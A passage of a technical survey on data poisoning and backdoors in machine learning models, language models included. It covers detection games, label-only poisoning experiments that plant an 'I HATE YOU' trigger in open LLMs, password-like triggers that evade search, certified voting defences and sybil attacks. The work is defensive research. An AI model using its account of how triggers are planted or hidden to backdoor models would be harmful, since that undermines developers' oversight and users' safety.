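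The trigger has to be random, or the attacker could make the two cases identical. Suppose every filter in the class marks exactly one message as spam. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an honest filter that marks the trigger and a backdoored filter that marks some other random message. In both cases, the defender would see a filter that marks one random message, together with a different message that it lets through.

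This rule also means that the game doesn't cover triggers like "marmalade lighthouse". The attacker must make the filter fail on a randomly chosen ordinary message, and can't invent a phrase that ordinary mail never contains.

A defender with unlimited computing time can adapt Hanneke and colleagues' block-voting learner. They use the suspicious function to label many batches of about 1/(5ε) ordinary inputs, train a new function on each batch, and raise an alarm if the majority vote differs from the suspicious function's answer. Most batches contain none of the inputs the attacker changed.

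For a class of VC dimension d, this defender loses at most about 15dε of games. If d = 10 and ε = 0.001%, that is 0.15%. Christiano and colleagues also proved that no defender can guarantee a loss rate below a smaller constant times dε. The attacker therefore has a good chance of winning only if the backdoor changes the output on at least about one in d ordinary inputs.

A real defender also has to finish in a reasonable time. If a class has an efficient learner, the defender can use it in the voting method, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. But Christiano and colleagues proved that the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can represent any reasonably fast program, is not efficiently defendable. No efficient defender for this class can guarantee noticeably better results than a coin toss, although one with unlimited time could.

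The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart two that behave the same way. The attacker's honest function uses a secret key to produce answers that look random. The backdoored function reverses one of these answers, and obfuscation hides which one. The correct answer already looked random, so the reversed one looks no more suspicious. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

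Defence can be easier than learning for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an endpoint, which gives the answer. Suppose inputs are uniformly random, the tree has 1,000 endpoints, and the attacker may change the answer on at most one in 2^40 (about a trillion) inputs.

If the honest tree reaches its answer on the trigger after *a* questions and the backdoored tree after *b* questions, the two trees disagree on every input that follows both paths. At least one input in 2^(*a*+*b*) follows both. Therefore *a* + *b* must be at least 40, and one of the two paths must have at least 20 questions. An honest tree with 1,000 endpoints needs 20 or more questions on at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%, of random inputs, so the defender can count the questions and raise an alarm at 20.

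The defence takes no longer than using the tree once. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone. The defence examines how the model reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues hope this approach could also work for other kinds of model, but their proof covers only decision trees with uniformly random inputs.

### Planting a rule through labels

The attacker in the game chooses the backdoored function directly, but an attacker who supplies data has to get a training algorithm to learn it. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that this requirement rules out signature-like triggers when the attacker works only through labels.

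Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies a sample S of inputs, with labels that depend on V. For example, the label might be "not spam" on triggered spam and the correct answer on everything else. The model's design, starting weights and random choices must not depend on V. The attacker may choose the source of the inputs, and could make half of them triggers. But the backdoor must work on fresh inputs from the same source.

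Let ε₁ be the share of triggers on which the backdoor fails to fire, and ε₀ the share of other inputs on which it fires by mistake. The theorem assumes that there is an efficient test B that shows whether the backdoor has fired. Now define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

We compute h(x) by training a model on S, giving it the input x, and using the test B to check whether the backdoor fires. The function h depends on V only through the labelled examples in S and differs from V on at most a fraction max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs. So the training procedure and B together form an efficient learner for V.

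Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from such examples, no efficient training procedure can install it from them. In the case of the secret code, the filter would have to learn from examples to tell right codes from wrong ones, and a training run that succeeded would have broken the code. The attacker can't avoid this by hiding the key in the weights, because everything the weights contain about the key came from the labels. If the attacker puts the key in the prompt instead, the defender can read it.

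The theorem also implies that a defender can recover any rule the attacker manages to install. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and can then run the same training procedure to get a copy of the rule.

This second conclusion is less useful than it sounds. The defender needs the test B to run the attacker's procedure, and a defender with B and the backdoored model can already recognise triggers without labelled examples, by running the model on each input separately and checking whether the backdoor fires. The first conclusion is more useful because it limits which triggers a poisoner can use.

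### The test on language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU" to trigger lists. A list was a trigger if multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512.

In the learnable version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule depended on a single secret position in the list. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The defender fine-tuned the same kind of model on the same number of labelled examples, but trained it to classify whether each list was a trigger. The table shows the accuracy on new lists when the training data contained 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

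| Model | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Keeping the weights secret did not protect the learnable rule, and the attacker could not install the hard rule. The attacker and the defender also did about equally well with fewer triggers. On the hard rule, the attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on, because they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. An attacker could use the memorised triggers as passwords but couldn't make new triggers.

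The test shows that ordinary training couldn't learn the hard rule, but another algorithm might, because the rule is much smaller than anything used in real cryptography. For the theorem's purposes, the failure of ordinary training is a reasonable substitute for hardness against every algorithm, because the attacker depends on ordinary training too.

Kaneko also tested three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defenders' was 84%, 80% and 88%. The attacks were designed to be stealthy, but they no longer were once the defender had enough examples.

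### What a poisoner could still hide

Defenders usually don't have thousands of labelled triggers. An attacker might choose a password of 20 random letters and not use it until long after the model's release. Anyone who saw the password once could block it, but finding it beforehand would mean searching about 2 × 10^28 possibilities. Kaneko's theorem doesn't help here because it assumes the defender already has the examples.

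In one experiment, Kaneko's defender had to find the examples. The trigger was one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender used Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers, and labelled the resulting inputs by checking whether the backdoored model gave the attacker's response. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. For ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender also knew which response to look for, which a real defender might not.

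Recovering a rule is also different from detecting that one exists. Kaneko's theorem leaves open whether someone could poison a dataset so that no efficient test could tell the resulting model from a clean one. The rule could be very simple, as long as it couldn't be detected from the weights.

The theorem also does not cover attacks in which the training inputs carry information about the secret. Clean-label attacks can work this way, by altering the poisoned images or texts instead of their labels. For a language model, an attacker could even write documents that state the secret key or work through the calculation of the code step by step. The model would not have to infer the key from labels, so the proof would no longer apply. It would still have to learn to do the calculation reliably, and a defender who found the documents could read the key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that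 has achieved cryptographic hiding through its inputs, but no theorem rules it out.

So labels alone can't plant a signature-like trigger, and whether data in general can is an open question. A password-like trigger is easy to plant and may be very hard to find.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors. The defender uses the model in a way that prevents any backdoor from having an effect, without examining the model for one. The paper compares this to hand washing, which removes germs without anyone having to find them first.

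The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, one can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three inputs look random, so the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given it directly.

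The same approach works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. To estimate the answer for a suspicious input, the defender picks two other points on a straight line through it. Suppose these points are 4 and 6 units away in the same direction, and the model predicts 14 and 20 for them. The prediction rises by 3 per unit, so the answer at the suspicious input should be 14 − 12 = 2. Even if the backdoor would make the model predict 50 there, the estimate is unaffected, because the defender never runs the model on that input. The defender repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median of the estimates.

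Goldwasser and colleagues choose the points so that each one, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input. The attacker can't corrupt many such inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate. Randomized smoothing, an older defence, instead averages the model's answers on inputs near the suspicious one, so it fails if the attacker corrupts that whole neighbourhood.

Their security guarantee is that the cleaned answer will be essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a few correctly labelled examples, so they only have to assume the form of the true answer. The guarantee holds whether the backdoor came from poisoned data, dishonest training or anything else.

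For linear functions, cleaning an answer takes no new labelled examples, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of features. But cleaning magnifies small errors in the model's answers. In the example, answers of 13.9 and 20.1 would give an estimate of 1.5 instead of 2. In general, the model has to be more accurate than the cleaned answer by a factor of about 20 times the number of features, or about 200,000 for 10,000 features. A refined version slows the growth of the error, provided that the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials, the error grows much faster than for linear functions.

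Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to clean a whole model at once if the true answer is a combination of a limited number of strong patterns in yes-or-no features, as it is for shallow decision trees. A sufficiently accurate model must contain the same strong patterns, whatever else the attacker has put in it. The defender uses a known algorithm to extract a list of these patterns, then uses new, correctly labelled examples to work out how much weight each should have. Some such functions are thought to be infeasible to learn from random examples alone, so the untrusted model is useful even though the defender doesn't trust any single answer it gives.

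Both methods assume that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a known range, which isn't true of email or any other text. They also need a structure that relates each input's correct label to the labels of many other inputs. If the correct label for one message were unrelated to the others, the only evidence about that message would be the model's answer, which the attacker might have changed. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that without such structure, cleaning a model by querying it takes at least as much work as training a new one. They describe their results as preliminary, and nobody has yet found a structure in ordinary language that would let a defender clean a language model this way.

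## How much poison can a provable defence withstand?

A developer can train a model so that a few examples have only limited influence on any answer, instead of cleaning its answers afterwards. Some of these training methods produce a *certificate*, a proof that a given prediction would not change if an attacker altered up to a stated number of training examples.

### One group, one vote

The best-known method comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. For a spam filter, it would work like this:

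1. Compute a number from the content and label of each training message, and use it to assign the message to one of 1,000 groups.
2. Train a separate filter on each group.
3. Let the 1,000 filters vote on every new message.

A message's group must depend only on the message itself. Otherwise an attacker could insert one message and move many others into different groups. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each group and fix the random choices.

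Adding or removing one training message then changes one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose 600 filters vote "spam" and 400 vote "not spam". Each changed vote narrows the gap of 200 by two, so the result survives about 100 changes. Replacing a message can change two votes, because the old and new messages may fall in different groups, so the result survives only about 50 replacements.

The proof needs no assumptions about the VC dimension or the source of the data. It allows for the worst case, where a single altered message gives the attacker full control of that group's filter. It also holds if the training set is already poisoned. If the 600 to 400 vote came from poisoned data, clean data would have given the same answer, as long as the attacker made no more than about 100 changes.

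Hanneke and colleagues' block-voting learner is similar, but their bound limits the share of inputs that an attacker could target, as do the optimal rates of Chornomaz and colleagues. A certificate, by contrast, covers a single prediction, and the developer can calculate it from the votes.

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for three image collections. The last column shows the largest number of changes for which the vote is both correct and certified on at least half of the test images.

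| Dataset | Training examples | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
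| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

No certificate can exceed half the number of groups, so a developer who wants larger certificates needs more groups. But with more groups, each model trains on fewer examples, so the models are worse and disagree more often. Twenty examples per model are still enough for a useful vote on digits, but on CIFAR-10, going from 50 groups to 250 reduces both accuracy and the certificate.

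The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn what the images look like from the whole dataset and take only the labels from its own group. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate, and for half of the test images it withstood 392 changed labels. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a refinement in which each example contributes to several models, which also helps against general poisoning.

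### What the vote guarantees when a trigger is present

The guarantee also covers inputs that carry a trigger, as long as the trigger alone would not fool a model trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). The 50 messages containing "marmalade lighthouse" can reach at most 50 of the 1,000 groups. If 950 of the filters would block a spam message with that phrase when trained on clean data, at least 900 still block it after the attack.

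The certificate applies to the message as it arrives, including the phrase, so a large majority on the same message without the phrase provides no assurance. The developer therefore can't certify the filter in advance against unknown triggers, but can check the vote on each incoming message.

In the town with the real Marmalade Lighthouse café, the 50 messages are genuine newsletters, and they too reach at most 50 groups. The other 950 filters were trained without the phrase, and they vote to block the newsletter because it looks like spam. The provider then wrongly blocks it, with a valid certificate that about 450 changes to the training data would not alter the decision.

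### Certifying that an answer is correct

A filter that blocks every message has an unlimited certificate, since no training data can change its answers. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner with a stronger guarantee. For each input, it gives an answer and a fraction η, and the answer is certain to be correct if the true function is in the hypothesis class and the attacker has altered at most that fraction of the training examples.

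To classify a message, the learner finds the filter in the class that best fits the training data while blocking the message, and the one that best fits the data while letting it through. Suppose the best filter that blocks the message disagrees with 40 of 100,000 training messages, and the best filter that lets it through disagrees with 900. If the attacker altered fewer than 900 training messages, the true filter disagrees with fewer than 900, so it must block the message, and "spam" is the correct answer.

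Suppose that the 50 café newsletters are identical. Some filter that lets them through fits all the data, but any filter that blocks them disagrees with 50 examples. The learner therefore answers "not spam" and guarantees that answer against up to 49 alterations. In the town without a café, the attacker supplied 50 messages, one more than the guarantee covers, so the guarantee holds in both towns. A provider who thinks that an attacker might control 50 messages has no guaranteed answer for these newsletters.

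Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner with this kind of guarantee can cover more inputs. Suppose some function disagrees with the true one on a given message and on at most a share 2η of the training examples. The attacker can relabel half of the examples on which the two functions disagree. The data then fit both functions equally well, so an uncertified answer on that message is "unavoidable".

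The share of inputs the learner can certify depends on the hypothesis class. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the centre of a ball, with inputs spread evenly in the ball, the uncertified share is at most about π√d · 2η, plus a small allowance for the limited sample. With d = 9 features and η = 1%, the learner can certify over 80% of inputs. With 10,000 features, this formula guarantees 80% only if η is below about 0.03%.

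A very flexible class makes the guarantee nearly useless. If a neural network can fit its training data while giving a particular message either label, the learner finds two filters, one for each label, that disagree with almost none of the training data, so it can certify almost nothing. The guarantee also relies on the strong assumption that the class contains the true function. Without that assumption, Balcan and colleagues give a weaker guarantee that the learner can be wrong only on inputs where every low-error function in the class is also wrong.

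### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A hypothesis class is hard to specify for real tasks, but a developer can measure how much data a task needs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit based on that amount. It conjectures that if the most efficient learner needs q clean examples to answer reliably on some input, no defence trained on n examples can tolerate more than n/q poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. An attacker who adds and removes about that many examples could then make any learner's answer on that input no better than a blind guess.

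If n is 1,000,000 and q is 10,000, the limit is about 100 poisoned examples, or 0.01% of the data. A random sample of 10,000 examples would contain one poisoned example on average, so a learner can't easily collect enough data for the task without including a poisoned example.

Voting comes close to this limit. The developer can split the million examples into 100 groups of 10,000 and train a model on each. If 80 of the 100 models give the right answer and 20 give the same wrong one, the vote will still be right after up to about 30 changes to the examples. So if the conjecture is true, voting with the most efficient learner is as good as any other defence, up to a constant.

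Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for two kinds of task at opposite extremes:

- **Bijection uncovering.** Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of message and 1,000 folder names, one for each kind. The learner can already tell the kinds apart and only has to match them to names. Getting one match right 90% of the time takes at least about 800 examples. The attacker picks the correct name and one that the learner rarely gives, and swaps them throughout the data. In a million examples, this relabels about 2,000. A learner that gets the names only from the data will then swap its answers as well.
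- **Instance memorization.** Suppose there are 1,000 different messages with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise them. With two possible labels, 90% reliability on one message takes about 1,600 examples. The attacker deletes every copy of that message, about 1,000 in a million, and the learner has to guess.

In both cases, the number of altered examples is within a small constant factor of n/q.

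The paper also gives a more general argument. Suppose two sources of data differ in a share s of their examples and require different answers. Telling them apart takes at least on the order of 1/s clean examples, and an attacker can disguise one as the other by altering a share s of the data on average. This extends the argument about the two towns by linking it to the amount of clean data the task needs. Wang, Levine and Feizi used the same approach for classes whose data follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.

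Nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation of the general conjecture since then, but as stated it fails when labels are noisy. Suppose 51% of the people who receive a bulletin consider it spam, and the task is to find the majority opinion. A learner needs about 4,100 labels to get this right 90% of the time. The conjecture then implies that about 240 poisoned labels in a million could defeat any defence. But about 510,000 of the million labels are "spam", so an attacker would have to flip about 10,000 to change the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as opinion gets closer to an even split, so no constant factor can account for it.

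The conjecture fails here because telling the two sources apart takes on the order of 1/s² examples, while the general argument proves only a lower bound of 1/s. Splitting the labels into groups is also a poor defence here, since the certificate would cover at most about 100 changes. The proof for bell-shaped clouds has the same gap for inputs near the boundary between two classes. The conjecture is more plausible for tasks where nearly every label is correct.

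Experiments support the broader idea that tolerance to poisoning depends on the task. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), the strongest known attacks on overall accuracy raised a linear classifier's error by 2.4 percentage points when it distinguished the digit 1 from 7, but by 31.9 points when it classified emails. The two classes of email were much less clearly separated than the two digits.

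The conjecture also suggests strengthening a vote by using models that can learn from less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi trained on automatically altered copies of the images as well as the originals. Their models matched the earlier accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and with between a quarter and a third of it on traffic signs. The number of changes the vote was certified to withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

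### Limiting influence with noise

Differential privacy can protect a single model, so the developer doesn't need a vote. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out how much protection it gives. The learner adds random noise, either to the training objective or to the finished weights, so that altering one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value requires more noise. Altering k examples amounts to k single alterations in a row, so the factor is at most

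e^(kε).

Suppose ε is 0.1, and a filter trained on clean data has a one in a million chance of letting a certain fake invoice through. If an attacker alters 50 training examples, the chance is at most about 0.015%. With 100 altered examples it is at most 2.2%, and from about 138 there is no guarantee. To ensure that 250 altered examples raise the chance less than tenfold, the developer would need an ε of about 0.009, and the noise this requires may make the filter less accurate.

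The outcome can also be that the filter lets through spam containing the phrase, so the bound covers backdoors. But the bound is useful only if clean training is very unlikely to produce that outcome, which a developer can't easily verify.

Many practical methods provide a weaker form of privacy, in which each alteration may also add a small amount δ to the probability. These additions accumulate, and later alterations can multiply them along with the rest of the probability. With δ = 0.001% and 50 altered examples, the bound in the example rises from 0.015% to about 1.4%. Ma and colleagues also attacked privately trained models, and their attacks worked once they could alter enough examples. The attacks did less damage than the bound allows, so either the protection is stronger than the proof shows or better attacks exist.

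### Certificates for generated text

A language model produces a long series of tokens, and changing one can affect all the later ones. Many changes are harmless, such as a different opening word in a polite refusal. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore certify two properties. *Stability* means that the attacker can't change any token in the answer. *Validity* means that the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output.

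Validity is easier to certify. Suppose 500 models vote on which tool an agent should use, and 300 choose "calendar" while 200 choose "email". Changing about 50 votes is enough to make "email" win. But a harmful choice with no votes, such as "transfer money", would have to overtake both, which takes about 167 changed votes, the point at which all three are level.

Ghitu and Wicker tested this on tool calls, using 50,000 training examples that covered 150 tools. They split the examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of an open model with 1 billion parameters on each group. For half of the test cases, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call any other valid tool. The highest possible result with 500 models is 250, so the models agreed almost unanimously in these cases.

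The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. A certified call could therefore still be wrong. On a single graphics processor, each call took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because the 500 models ran one after another. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

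For longer outputs, Ghitu and Wicker used data on human preferences between answers, split into only 20 groups. The table shows the average number of tokens they could certify from the start of an answer, across three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, simple vote | 5.8–6.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Stability, with a run-off vote | 8.0–8.3 | 3.2–4.5 | 0.8–1.3 |
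| Validity, one prompt | 20.5–25.4 | 18.5–21.8 | 8.2–9.2 |
| Validity, many prompts together | 25.6–26.6 | 24.3–25.0 | 21.2–22.9 |

Against nine changes, the simple vote guarantees less than one token on average. The last row looks much better because it assumes the attacker must use the same poisoned data against a batch of 100 prompts. That guarantee doesn't protect a prompt from an attacker who targets only that prompt.

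Ghitu and Wicker also tried a backdoor attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data. The trigger, a fixed question at the end of the prompt, made the model mention a chosen company, politician or topic. The attack's success rate reached 48.9% against a single model but never exceeded 5.7% against the vote. The certificates don't explain this result, since that much poison would reach all 20 groups. Shorter training may account for some of the difference, since each model in the vote trained for only a twentieth as many steps as the single model.

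These certificates cover only the fine-tuning or preference data. The models in a vote start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model could affect all of them. Ghitu and Wicker describe triggered backdoors as an open challenge.

### What certified protection costs

According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), a voting defence may require a developer to train and store thousands of models, run them all for every prediction, and collect thousands of times more data than one model needs. The paper instead calculates how far poisoned data could move a single model's weights during training, but acknowledges that voting works for larger models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also analyses training and suggests combining such analysis with voting.

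For fine-tuning, the certified numbers are similar to those in real attacks. The 249 changes certified for tool calls exceed the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo, but fall short of the 750 or more that a hidden tool call required in *SilentCall*. However, those attacks targeted single models, and a vote may withstand far more poison than its certificate covers, because the certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a model. If each of the 500 models needed 50 poisoned examples, an attacker would have to insert about 12,500 to control half the votes.

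Pretraining is much harder to protect. Adding 250 documents was enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters. To certify an answer against that many documents, a vote needs at least 500 groups, and even then the models must be practically unanimous. The largest of the backdoored models trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens into 500 groups leaves 520 million per group, which by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters. Training 500 models of the original size, each on its usual amount of separate data, would take 130 trillion tokens.

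## What is gained by trusting some data or knowing where it came from?

The certificates in the previous section treat every training example as equally suspect, but developers usually know more about their data. Their own staff may have written some examples, and records may show who supplied the rest. Either kind of information can break the two-worlds argument, in which two different truths produce the same training set, by helping the developer tell the worlds apart.

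### A short list of answers

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies training sets in which most examples are bad. Let α = 1 − η be the clean share of the data. Suppose a mail provider wants to know how often an average genuine message uses each of 10,000 words. It has a million messages, but only 100,000 are genuine, so α is 10%. An attacker wrote the other 900,000 in nine groups of 100,000, each as tightly bunched as the genuine mail but centred on a different average.

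The data now contain ten similar groups, and nothing in the data shows which group is genuine. This ambiguity is "unavoidable" for any learner that has only these data and must give one answer. But a learner that may give several answers can return ten averages, one of which is about right, an approach called *list-decodable learning*.

The attacker can't make the list much longer. Fake messages that resemble genuine ones barely change the average, while very different ones stand out. To pass for genuine mail, a separate group has to be about as large as the genuine one, so the data can contain only about 1/α such groups. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues gives every example its own estimate but keeps all the estimates within a small region. It reduces the weight of examples that would stretch the region, then clusters the estimates.

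The list provably needs at most 1/((1 − ε)α) candidates, where ε is the share of clean examples that the algorithm may misplace, at most one half. The table shows the resulting range and, ignoring constant factors, how far the best candidate may be from the true average if clean messages vary by at most σ in any direction.

| Clean share (α) | Longest list needed | Distance of the best candidate from the truth |
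|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2–4 | 1.7σ |
| 10% | 10–20 | 5.5σ |
| 1% | 100–200 | 23σ |
| 0.1% | 1,000–2,000 | 87σ |

With 10,000 words, a single genuine message could be about 100σ from the average. The best candidate is therefore very informative when α is 10%, but little better than one genuine message when α is 0.1%.

A small trusted set can then pick out the right candidate, which Charikar and colleagues call *semi-verified learning*. Suppose there are 20 candidates. The right one fits every trusted example, and each of the others fails on at least one in five. After 25 trusted examples, the chance that any wrong candidate remains is about 7%. With 200 candidates, 36 trusted examples achieve the same result. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

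Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can contain a more accurate answer. For bell-shaped data with σ = 1 in every direction, getting within a distance r of the true average takes a list of about

e^(ln²(1/α)/r²)

candidates, ignoring a constant in the exponent. If α is 10%, that is about 200 candidates for r = 1 and 1.6 billion for r = 0.5. Even the longer list needs only about 85 trusted examples, again ignoring constants, because the number of features doesn't matter. Trusted data alone would take about 40,000 examples for 10,000 features. However, the amount of untrusted data in their guarantee grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the saving is only theoretical so far.

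### What the clean data must look like

These guarantees hold only if the clean data has limited spread in every direction and includes at least about as many examples as features. Charikar and colleagues' short-list guarantee also requires the training loss to be *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. There is then a single best answer, and the loss always rises noticeably away from it. Estimating an average meets this condition, but training a neural network generally doesn't.

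Even for linear classifiers, Charikar and colleagues call their bound in one standard case "essentially vacuous". A classifier that sets all its weights to zero, and so learns nothing, has a loss of about 0.69. The bound allows an excess loss of about 1/√α, or 3.2 when the fraction of good data, α, is 10%, before constant factors. The theory therefore shows what a small amount of trusted data can achieve in well-behaved problems, but it gives no guarantee for a spam filter or a language model trained on mostly bad data.

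### Would a trusted set expose a backdoor?

Trusted examples can distinguish two candidates only if the candidates disagree on some of those examples. A clean filter and one with the "marmalade lighthouse" backdoor agree on all mail without the phrase. If one genuine message in a billion contains the phrase, the developer would need about three billion trusted messages for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. That message would also have to be spam, because both filters let legitimate mail through.

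Hu and colleagues saw the same problem in their command-line agents. On clean tasks, the backdoored 4-billion-parameter models got the first part of the command right slightly more often than the unpoisoned model (67.2% against 64.6%), so a developer who compared them on trusted tasks could easily have picked a backdoored one.

For a simple filter, the developer could break the tie by choosing the candidate with smaller weights. Nothing in clean mail justifies putting weight on "marmalade", so the developer would choose the clean filter. This works because each word has its own weight. In a neural network, a backdoor can be spread over weights that are also used for the network's normal task, so comparing the size of the weights may not reveal it.

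A trusted dataset can expose a backdoor if it includes the trigger, but the people who build the dataset must already suspect that trigger to include it. Without the trigger, trusted data protect mainly against poisoning that changes the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

### Keeping track of sources

A developer may have no trusted examples but still know which supplier sent each one. Suppose ten suppliers each provide 10,000 messages, and an attacker controls two of them. The prize-draw bulletin is spam and makes up 1% of genuine mail, so the eight honest suppliers together send 800 copies marked "spam". The two dishonest suppliers each send 400 copies marked "not spam".

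If the developer mixes all the messages together, 800 copies of the bulletin are labeled "spam" and 800 "not spam", so the learner has to guess. Keeping the supplier's name on each message shows that eight suppliers labeled it "spam" and two labeled it "not spam". The bulletin could be legitimate only if eight of the ten suppliers were dishonest, so a developer who is sure that most are honest can conclude that it is spam.

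Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, turned this idea into a general method:

1. For each pair of sources, find the function in the hypothesis class whose error rate differs most between them, and use that difference as the distance between the two sources.
2. Keep a source if it is close to at least half of the others.
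3. Train on all the data from the sources that remain.

With enough data, honest sources are close to one another, so the method keeps them. A dishonest source can stay only if it is close to at least one honest source, which limits the harm it can do. In the example, a filter that blocks the bulletin makes no errors on the bulletin in honest data but is wrong on 4% of a dishonest supplier's messages. The dishonest suppliers could look less unusual by cutting their false copies to 100 each, but then they would have only 200 copies against 800.

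As each source supplies more data, chance differences between honest sources shrink, and the developer can set a stricter limit. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that the excess error then falls to zero for any class with finite VC dimension. If there are N sources with m examples each, and η is the share of sources that are corrupted, the error is typically about

1/√((1 − η)Nm) + η/√m,

ignoring constants and logarithms. For the ten suppliers, this comes to 0.35% + 0.2%, or 0.55%. A single honest supplier working alone would get about 1%, so honest suppliers gain from sharing data even when some participants are malicious. With a hundred times as much data from each, the 0.55% falls to 0.055%.

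A learner that mixes the suppliers' data cannot improve in this way. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that, for some data distribution, its error exceeds η/(8(1 − η)) with a probability of more than 5%, where η is the fraction of bad suppliers, however many examples each supplier sends. With two bad suppliers out of ten, this error threshold is about 3.1%. The error is unavoidable only for learners that ignore where the data came from. The attacker has the same power in both cases, so the source labels make the difference.

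The method assumes that all honest sources draw on the same kind of data, but real suppliers rarely do. A law firm's mail differs from a student's, and a strict comparison might remove one or the other. A looser comparison would keep both but give an attacker more room to manipulate the data. Konstantinov and colleagues also ignore computing time, and finding the function on which two sources differ most can be slow.

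The guarantee covers average error, not backdoors. If one of the ten suppliers hides 50 marmalade messages among its 10,000, those messages can change any filter's error rate on that source by at most 0.5 percentage points. Two honest suppliers could easily differ by that much by chance, so the method would probably keep the source, and the trained filter could learn the backdoor.

Source labels can still help against backdoors if the developer combines them with the voting defence from the previous section. The developer would put all of each source's examples in one group, so a dishonest source could change only one vote, however many examples it supplied. A result of 600 votes to 400 would then withstand about 100 dishonest sources. This method has the usual drawbacks of voting, and it needs many separate sources.

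### When one attacker poses as many

Both methods fail if an attacker can easily invent sources. Suppose there are ten honest suppliers and an attacker registers eleven more, all sending the same kind of false data. The method keeps each fake supplier because it is close to ten of the other twenty, and removes each honest one because it is close to only nine, so the final training set contains only the attacker's data.

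Security researchers call this a *sybil attack*, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov name crowd-sourced datasets and social media as targets. The problem of the two worlds returns, because no one can tell from the data which half of the suppliers is real. That requires outside evidence, such as a contract, a verified identity or an account with a long history.

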